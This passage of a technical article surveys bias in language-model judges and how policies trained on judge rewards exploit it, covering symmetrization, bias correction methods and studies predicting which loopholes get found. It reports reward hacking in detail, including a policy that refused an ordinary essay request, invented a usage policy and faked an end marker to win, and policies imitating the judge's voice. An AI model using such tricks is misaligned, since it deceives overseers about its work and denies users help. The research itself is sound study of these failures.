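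Human labels can also replace the judges' taste with people's. Ranking 20 chatbots from human votes alone requires estimating 19 independent scores. *DIAL* can instead start from the consensus of the position-corrected judges and use the votes to estimate one number, how strongly that consensus predicts human choices. With n human votes, random error adds about 19/(2n) to the prediction loss of the first method and 1/(2n) to that of the second. The second method also has a fixed loss Δ, because the judges' consensus differs from human taste. It is better only while n is below 9/Δ, which is 900 votes if Δ is 0.01. Beyond that point, the judges' shared bias adds more loss than their consensus saves by reducing random error. *DIAL* therefore adjusts the weight it gives the judges as human votes accumulate.

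Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

Human labels have errors too. If people also overrate confident answers, calibrating a judge to their labels preserves that bias. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that many rating criteria have more than one valid interpretation. Giving each item a single "correct" label hides reasonable disagreement, and a judge may be marked wrong for choosing another valid reading.

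### Adding only the suspect feature

An evaluator can also show the judge the same answer with and without the suspect feature. Both versions have the same quality θ, so the log-odds between them are β times the difference in the feature. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* calls this a paired rendering design and recommends it when the verdicts alone can't identify the bias. The outside information is the evaluator's knowledge that the edit leaves quality unchanged. That assumption is easy to defend when the edit adds a note about what reviewers thought, and harder when it rewrites the answer in a more confident tone.

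Xu and colleagues used edits of this kind to find the directions inside the judges. Subtracting a direction on held-out cases gave at least 80% of the improvement seen on the cases used to estimate it. They present this as a test of the mechanism, not a method for everyday grading, and it requires access to the model's internal states.

This design cannot measure self-preference, because no edit can change who wrote a text while leaving the text the same. Attaching another model's name to an answer tests only how the judge reacts to names, and a judge can recognize its own style, or simply like it, without seeing a name. Estimating self-preference requires an independent measure of quality, such as the human scores that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used.

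### Separating quality from shared errors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to find weights that cancel a shared error without using correct labels. Its model treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, a few shared influences such as length, and noise. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, works in four steps.

1. Measure how the judges' scores vary together over many answers.
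2. Separate links between particular judges from the few factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest of these factors as quality and the rest as shared errors.
4. Combine the scores with weights that follow the quality factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, is meant for yes-or-no labels and preferences. It sorts answers into a few hidden types and compares three groups of judges. The panels had 11 to 20 small models.

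| Data set and measure | Plain average | Majority vote | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, average error | 0.686 | 0.851 | 0.623 | – |
| Yelp reviews, average error | 1.037 | 0.923 | 0.694 | – |
| Summary preferences, accuracy | 68.3% | 60.0% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Forum answers (SHP), accuracy | 63.4% | 62.6% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Safer of two answers, accuracy | 71.7% | 69.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |

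Zhao and colleagues report their largest reduction, 26.8%, on UltraFeedback compared with majority voting. Compared with the plain average, the reduction is 9%. CARE-SVD did worse than the plain average on three of the six tasks with labels or preferences, counting one very similar to the last row, so an evaluator who picks the wrong version can lose accuracy. The gains are still larger than Kohli's results for other methods would suggest. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit but did not test one.

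The assumption in step 3 supplies information that the scores don't contain. If length affects the judges' scores more strongly than quality does, CARE-SVD will label length as quality and weight the judges accordingly. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings, which again requires labels. A bias that raises every score equally doesn't change how the scores vary together, so this method can't detect it.

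Adding a fake citation moved the combined score by 0.233 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.325 for the plain average. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a method that gave every answer the same score would show no change.

### Asking the judge to check itself

Yin and colleagues compared two simple remedies on seven biases. One warns the judge about a specific bias before it decides. In the other, self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, then checks it for that bias and decides again. Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. In the citation test, the wrong answer cited a fabricated source and the correct one cited none. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

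| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-debiasing only 28. In the typical failure, Claude recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Warnings about position had mixed results, as in earlier studies. They made Claude slightly less consistent and the other two judges slightly more consistent.

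The outside information here is the description of the bias. Yin and colleagues also asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, and concluded that this works nearly as well as naming the bias. Their results support this for position and emotional tone, where the general question did slightly better, but not for citations or length. On citations, the general question raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 when the prompt named the bias. On length, the gains were 0.8 and 4.6 points. Asking a judge to look for its own biases is therefore only a partial answer to biases that nobody has listed.

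The test's design also favors both remedies. The wrong answer always had the citation, so a judge that always chose the answer without one would score 100%. The test can't show whether a warning makes the judge distrust good sources as well. Checking this would require pairs in which the correct answer has a real citation and the wrong one has none.

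## What a policy learns from a symmetrized reward

A biased judge makes an evaluation wrong but doesn't change the answers being evaluated, whereas training on that judge's scores makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If one kind of answer scores slightly too high, the policy produces more of it. That kind of answer can come to dominate the output, even if the bias barely affected the average score at first.

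### How training enlarges a small bias

Developers usually reward a policy for high scores and penalize it for drifting from the model it started as. Let r be an answer's score, π₀ the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and π the trained policy's probability. Training then tries to maximize

average r − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

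π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. The objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π‖π\*), where π\* is this policy, and the KL divergence is positive unless π = π\*.

Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but the judge gives one of them 0.5 points too many. The starting model gives that kind 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which takes them from 1:99 to about 148:99, a share of about 60%. Before training, the bias raises the average score by only 0.005 points, which few benchmarks could detect. After training, it raises the average by about 0.3 points.

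The outcome depends heavily on β. The share would reach only 1.6% with β at 1, but 99.6% with β at 0.05. The favored answers can gain share even if they are worse than the others. If they were worse by 0.3 points, their net advantage would be 0.2 points, and at β = 0.1 their share would still grow from 1% to 7%.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this formula an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and some developers leave out the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set β to zero in most of their runs, after finding that a penalty neither improved the results nor stopped policies from exploiting the judge. Without a penalty, the policy eventually produces mostly the highest-scoring kind of answer, and the extent of this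 shift depends mainly on how long training lasts.

GRPO can enlarge a bias further because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 gets an undeserved bonus and the other 15 tie, its standardized score is √15, or about 3.9, whether the bonus is 0.5 points or 0.01. So a tiny bias matters most when a group's answers are otherwise about equally good.

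A judge's accuracy on existing answers poorly predicts what happens when a policy is trained on its scores. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 versus 0.86). Policies trained on the larger judge eventually got nearly perfect scores from it while their scores from the reference judge fell. Policies trained on the smaller judge kept getting higher scores from both it and the reference judge, although both judges' scores turned out to be wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* explains that a policy moves toward answers increasingly unlike those the reward model learned from, so errors measured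 on the old answers may not apply to the new ones.

The same formula applies whatever the source of the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in human raters' judgments could enter a reward model and then change the odds of the policy's responses. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that score individual reasoning steps. If such a model overrates a flawed step, that step can become disproportionately likely.

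### Which biases a policy can learn from

A policy can learn from a bias only if some of its possible answers gain more from that bias than others. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, and the order is random. Nothing the policy writes affects the chance that its answer comes first, so on average the bonus favors no kind of answer.

The slot effect still weakens the training signal. In the earlier example with a quality gap of 0.5 and a slot effect of 2, the better answer's lead in win rate shrinks from 24.5 percentage points to 10.7, so the policy needs more comparisons to learn which answer is better.

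The situation changes if an answer can exploit its position. An answer that opens with "Correction:" might gain only when it comes second, because the judge reads it as fixing the first answer. The table shows what such answers earn at β = 0.1 if they start at 1%, have no real advantage, and compete with answers that score the same in both orders.

| Undeserved gain in the two orders | Gain under the mean | Share after training | Gain under the minimum | Share after training |
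|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 11% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 1% | −0.5 | Under 0.01% |

Averaging halves a gain that appears in only one order. Because the gain is in an exponent, this reduces the share from 60% to 11%. The protection is lost if training continues or the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.05, the share is 60% again, even with the halved gain.

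Taking the minimum of the two scores removes a one-sided gain only if the two orders otherwise give equal scores. Suppose the judge gives an ordinary answer 6 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second. A trick that adds 0.5 only when the answer comes second raises the minimum from 5 to 5.5, so the policy keeps the whole gain. The mean would have halved it. With a minimum, the policy gains most from tricks that work in the form where the judge gives the lowest scores.

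A rule that counts a verdict only when both orders agree gives no credit for a trick that wins in one order and ties or loses in the other. But the rule ignores the size of the lead. If two answers are equally good and the judge has no noise or slot effect, a trick that adds 0.01 to one answer's score in both orders wins both comparisons and gets the same reward as a large difference in quality would. If the rule leaves all the answers in a group tied, they give GRPO no learning signal.

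None of these rules reduces a gain that is present in every form. Liu and colleagues found an example when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from the small reasoning judge. The policy's scores from the reference judge rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. By then it had stopped answering the questions. When a user asked for an essay about personal habits, it refused, inserted a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a usage policy that prohibited the request. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 answers by hand and found this strategy consistently.

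The reference judge still failed to detect this specific pattern after researchers changed the format, content and structure of its prompt and added rules against the pattern. A paraphrase ensemble built from those prompts would probably have kept most of the undeserved gain. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the pairwise judge on Arena-Hard-v2, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. Another policy, trained on a pairwise judge, invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. Even after a correction for style, this policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, about the same as OpenAI's o3.

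### Rewarding a judge for consistency

Developers also train judges with reinforcement learning, and can build the order swap into the judge's reward. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a judge a reward of 1 if it chose the better answer in both orders and 0 otherwise. They created 22,000 training pairs in which the better answer was known, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

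The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on PPE Correctness, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is correct. The last column follows from the published accuracies, because the four outcomes for a pair must add up to 100%.

| Training | Average accuracy over both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 21.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 22.4% |
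| Both orders, rewarded separately | 58.8% | 39.1% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.3% |

The consistency reward made the judge right in both orders more often, but average accuracy didn't improve. The judge changed its verdict less often when the order was swapped, but it got more than half of the newly stable pairs wrong in both orders. On JudgeBench, the same reward raised average accuracy by about 1 point compared with separate rewards, and the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders also rose by 1 point.

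The reward may explain this. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two answers is better. If it always picks the first, it is never right in both orders and gets no reward. If it picks at random each time, it gets a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. If it picks by a feature that stays with the answer when the order is swapped, such as length, and that feature is unrelated to quality, it is right in both orders half the time. The consistency reward therefore encourages an uncertain judge to replace position with another irrelevant feature. A policy trained on such a judge could exploit that feature in either order.

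Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each answer separately. It ranked 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score in 9.4%. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges' accuracy.

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links the two orders differently. For each pair, the judge produces 32 verdicts, 16 in each order. GRPO usually compares each verdict's reward with the average for the same prompt, which here means the 16 verdicts in the same order. This version also compares it with the average for all 32 and adds the two standardized results. If the judge does well in one order and badly in the other, the comparison with the shared average discourages its verdicts in the bad order as a whole, while the comparison within each order distinguishes better verdicts from worse ones.

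On JudgeBench, this raised the share of pairs that a 7-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%. Treating the two orders as separate training examples reached only 51.7%, even with twice the training time, and using the shared average alone brought no improvement. But the share of pairs with the same wrong verdict in both orders also rose, from 19.7% to 24.3%. Assuming the judge always gave a verdict, its average accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* trains models on pairs from Chatbot Arena with the same goal, and tests them on both orders of every pair and all 24 orders of four-option questions.

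Some developers instead balance the order while they train the policy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order when it collects rewards. Changing the order shifted the accuracy of one existing judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on one benchmark. The method's own judge was stable across orders, but these tests measure the judges, so they don't show how much the policy benefited from randomization.

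*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains policies on a pairwise judge's scores, averaged over both orders of each pair of answers. These policies outperformed those trained with a conventional reward model or a rule-based answer checker, though the judge's ability to reason could alone explain this. The paper also found that the judge had to be trained on answers sampled from the policy itself to give useful rewards.

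Pairwise rewards also slow training. Liu and colleagues found that training on a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training on one that scored answers separately.

### Matched prompts that differ in race or gender

The most direct test of symmetrization in training is *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026). They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as Black or white, or as female or male. They labeled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same advice in the same tone, as with requests for cooking instructions. They labeled another 379 dependent because the correct answer changes with the description, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the two answers could be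 the same or different.

The policy began as Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned a person, to limit any initial bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO on invariant pairs, using a reward model from the Skywork series.

The reward model was already biased. Demir and colleagues took answers that contained no words for race or gender and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. The table shows how much higher the same answer scored under the white or male version.

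| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt | Constant preference | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The constant preference is the average of the first two columns. It raises every score under one prompt equally, so GRPO removes it, just as it removes a constant slot bonus. The own-prompt bonus is half the difference between the columns. It rewards an answer for suiting the description of the person, so the policy can raise its reward by answering the two groups differently, even when the description is irrelevant.

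To symmetrize the reward, the researchers used a program that swaps words for race or gender in an answer, such as "she" and "he". Let x and x′ be the two versions of the prompt, y an answer to x, and τ(y) the answer after the swap. The averaged reward is

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

This method, ordinary GRPO and three other methods reached similar rewards on held-out prompts that didn't mention a person's race or gender.

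| Method | What it does | Typical remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Rewards a high score under the answer's own prompt | Stereotypes, different advice and tone, demographic commentary |
| Response matching | Penalizes differences in the probability of each next word | Short demographic phrases in otherwise similar answers |
| Reward averaging | Averages the scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of demographic commentary |
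| Matching expected rewards | Penalizes a gap between the average rewards for the two prompts | Talk of identity or diversity for one group, different advice |
| Matching under the same prompt | Scores both sets of answers under each prompt, then penalizes the gaps | Mostly commentary and disclaimers |

A panel of three language models graded four qualities: equal substance, equal assumptions about ability, equal tone, and no unrequested commentary. Ordinary GRPO did worst on all four. Reward averaging reduced stereotypes and differences in tone and substance, but the policy it trained added long, unrequested passages about race or gender.

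In one example, a man and a woman each ask about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. The man gets a plain comparison, while the woman also gets a section of "considerations for women" and a claim that women often prefer fixed rates. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because the reward for the woman's answer depends on that answer and a copy with the gender words swapped, not on the answer the man got. The copy, which claims that men often prefer fixed rates, may score just as well under the man's prompt.

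Demir and colleagues hypothesize that such commentary scores well under both prompts, so averaging would not remove the gain. They didn't test this directly, for example by scoring the same answers with and without the commentary. The hypothesis fits the broader argument of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit another.

### Why 10 and 2 beat 5 and 5

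Averaging doesn't require the two scores to be similar. An answer that scores 10 under its own prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it earns more than an answer that scores 5 under both. Demir and colleagues show that the averaged reward equals the answer's own score plus half the gap between the scores:

10 + ½(2 − 10) = 6.

The gap lowers the reward here only because the second score is lower. There is no separate penalty for a large gap.

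Under the minimum, the even answer would win by 5 to 2. It would also win if the developer took the mean of each answer's two scores and subtracted more than an eighth of the gap between them. But if commentary raised both of the even answer's scores to 8, that answer would win under all three rules.

Matching expected rewards addresses a different problem, the gap between the average reward for all the answers to one prompt and the average for the other. It adjusts each answer's reward to close that gap. If the averages are 7 and 5, the gap is 2. For an answer that scores 1.5 points above the other answers to its prompt, the researchers' setting of 0.1 gives an adjustment of 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The answer loses 0.3 if its group has the higher average and gains 0.3 if its group has the lower one. The gap can therefore close partly because the better-served group gets worse answers.

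The simple version of this method also requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their training doesn't ensure this. This reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher under white and male prompts, and matching the averages would treat that gap as a difference between the answers.

The last method in the table avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. To compare them under the woman's prompt, it first rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman. Any constant preference for one prompt then affects both averages equally. This method received the highest grades, but it penalizes only differences between the groups. If both sets contain commentary that scores equally well, the gap is zero and the commentary stays, which fits the problems that remained.

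These grades have limits. Each grader saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how it would look for the other group. Chance-corrected agreement between the graders was only 0.26 on invariant pairs, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. The researchers also chose the 0.1 setting partly because it gave the best grades, whereas reward averaging has no such setting to tune.

### Prompts where the difference matters

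For a dependent pair, averaging would reward the wrong behavior. If a program changes "female" to "male" in a good list of female filmmakers but leaves the names alone, the result isn't a good list of male filmmakers. In a second experiment, Demir and colleagues therefore trained on both kinds of pair, but used reward averaging or matching under the same prompt only for the invariant ones. The dependent pairs kept their ordinary rewards.

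The quality of answers to dependent prompts fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting level with either correction. The policies also continued to use information about race or gender where it was relevant. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the policy trained with matching was less accurate than the other two. This approach depends on the labels, which a language model assigned using rules developed with experts. People may disagree about when a description should change the answer.

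No method restored the starting model's equal treatment of the two groups. On DiscrimEval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people who differ only in their description, matching expected rewards left a gap far larger than the starting model's. In the experiment with both kinds of pair, the gap ended at the same level under ordinary GRPO and both corrections. The starting model's answers were even-handed but unhelpful, so it set a high standard only for equal treatment. Training with the reward model made the answers more helpful, but the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to race and gender. The corrections slowed the growth of bias without removing that preference.

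## Which remaining flaws a policy finds

A symmetrized judge still has many flaws, but a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. Which ones it exploits depends on the policy as well as the judge, because training can reinforce an answer only after the policy has produced it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first exploited flaw from a quantity they call exposure:

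exposure = N · p · a.

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and a is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of these wrongly accepted answers per step.

In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. A second pattern appeared in only 0.59% of answers, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 for the first pattern and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 for the second. Someone who tested only the judge would have worried more about the second pattern, but the policy began exploiting the first at step 60 and never exploited the second.

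### The seeded experiments

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved math problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that contain no real mathematical work but some judges accept as correct. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted these patterns on 471 problems.

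To make the patterns common enough to study, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages in a Latin square, so each pattern appeared at each percentage once.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 GRPO steps each. Four judges were used in six runs each, covering hard and easy problems and all three versions of the policy. The other three judges were used in three runs each, all on hard problems. The last three runs used a policy without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of the wrong answers that were accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks.

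The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. Six additional runs used only two seeded patterns each, chosen so that either acceptance or frequency alone would indicate the wrong one. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern exploited.

| Measure taken before training | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
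| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 4 |

Acceptance alone still predicted well which patterns would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's ordinary accuracy did worse than chance, at 38%. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

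In four other runs, a rule rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first in three of them. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

### Hard prompts and later takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It occurred there at exposures as low as 1.92. On easy problems, which the original policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, the policy exploited no pattern, even at an exposure of 9.4.

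GRPO's standardization probably explains much of this difference. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a standardized reward of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted non-answer therefore earned about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also drew on different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

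A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. This explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the starting policy's answers overall, and the pattern never spread.

Once one pattern fills most of a group later in training, the group's average acceptance rate is close to that pattern's own, so only a pattern with a higher rate can spread. In all six runs where a second pattern spread later, the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one run, a pattern with a 69% acceptance rate took hold at step 40, and another with an 86% rate took hold at step 50. Exposure before training predicts the first exploit, but not which pattern will dominate at the end.

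### How far these results apply

Before seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all of them, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. In the three unseeded runs, the policy exploited no flaw within 300 steps, even with hard problems and the most vulnerable judge. The experiments thus show which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often an ordinary policy would discover one.

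The seeding was also heavy in the main runs, where the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The runs with two patterns replaced only 3 to 3.8%. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from three fine-tuned policies, so they aren't 12 independent tests. All the evidence comes from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, one kind of task and 14 known patterns. A larger model may find a flaw that nobody has listed, and an evaluator can't calculate that flaw's exposure.

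### What symmetrization would change

Lyu and colleagues did not test a symmetrized judge, so this is an inference from their formula. Symmetrization can lower the rate at which a judge accepts a pattern, but it does not change how often the starting policy produces it. Suppose a developer uses two wordings of the judge's instructions, and the judge accepts pattern B on the same 80% of problems under both.

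| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2% | 1% |
| Acceptance, first wording | 90% | 80% |
| Acceptance, second wording | 10% | 80% |
| Exposure with the first wording only | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Exposure with the mean of both | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Exposure if both must accept | At most 0.5 | 2.0 |

Averaging over the two wordings weakens pattern A, but a policy is still more likely to exploit A before B. If the judge must accept under both wordings, the policy is more likely to exploit B first. Neither rule makes B harder to exploit, because the judge accepts it in every form.

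A stricter rule could even increase the reward for B, because it will also reject some correct answers, and an accepted answer gets a higher reward when fewer others in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, an accepted answer's standardized reward rises from 1.6 to 2.5 when the number of accepted answers falls from two to one.

Flaws like B exist. One is the refusal strategy that Liu and colleagues discovered. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving every question the same irrelevant response.

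### Rewards based on rubrics

For open-ended tasks, many developers give the judge a rubric for each prompt that lists criteria, such as facts the answer should mention. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. The judge can apply a criterion wrongly, or the rubric can leave out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models.

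| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered only the right general topic. This suggests that using both judges together would still leave many errors.

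The better judge did not make up for incomplete rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Paraphrasing such a rubric can't fix this imbalance, because every faithful paraphrase omits the same things. The panel may have its own bias against long answers, so the 78.4% doesn't measure exactly how much worse the trained model is.

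*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tested changing the rubric during training. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them on new questions every 20 steps. In the largest model's medical run, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

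The remedy is to drop a random part of the rubric at each step and score every answer in the group on the remaining criteria. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

Dropout can't remove a flaw's expected advantage. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, every answer's expected lead over its group is halved, and GRPO's standardization cancels the change. But dropout adds more noise to some answers' leads than to others'. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. Both have an expected lead of 2 points after dropout, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise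 slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, but they present this as an intuition, and they did only one training run per condition.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created the flaws themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They tested each of four features on two data sets, and the policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings.

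The bonus was always the same size, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers from the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Link between the feature and success | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Ratio 1.09, began at step 116 | Ratio 1.02, began at step 68 |
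| Middle | Ratio 0.86, began at step 301 | Ratio 0.91, began at step 91 |
| Weakest | Ratio 0.53, began at step 478 | Ratio 0.57, began at step 460 |

A feature that often accompanies good answers may become more common as the policy improves, which would increase the feature's exposure. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but if it holds, length and formatting would be among the first features a policy exploits, because they often accompany good answers.

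### The judge's ability and the policy's

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The reward was the average of the judge's eight votes. The policy still learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Later in training, nearly all its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or a critic. Averaging the votes couldn't remove the judge's error because it was systematic.

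Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one led the policy to exploit the judge faster, even with the same number of judgments. Adding a critic trained to find mistakes in the solutions worked better. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. Accuracy also held up for much longer with the critic. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise learned to win by writing long critiques.

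Kenton and colleagues found that the policy exploited a weaker judge faster. Using a weaker judge both lowered the judge's capability and widened the gap between policy and judge, so the result can't show which of the two sped up exploitation.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them with 12 combinations of policy and judge. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and solved school math problems, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges saw only the problem and the policy's solution, not the correct answer. If the gap between policy and judge sets the pace, a policy should take longer to fool a judge that is further ahead of it. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the opposite happened.

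| Policy and judge | Judge's lead over the policy | Steps until the policy fooled the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 |
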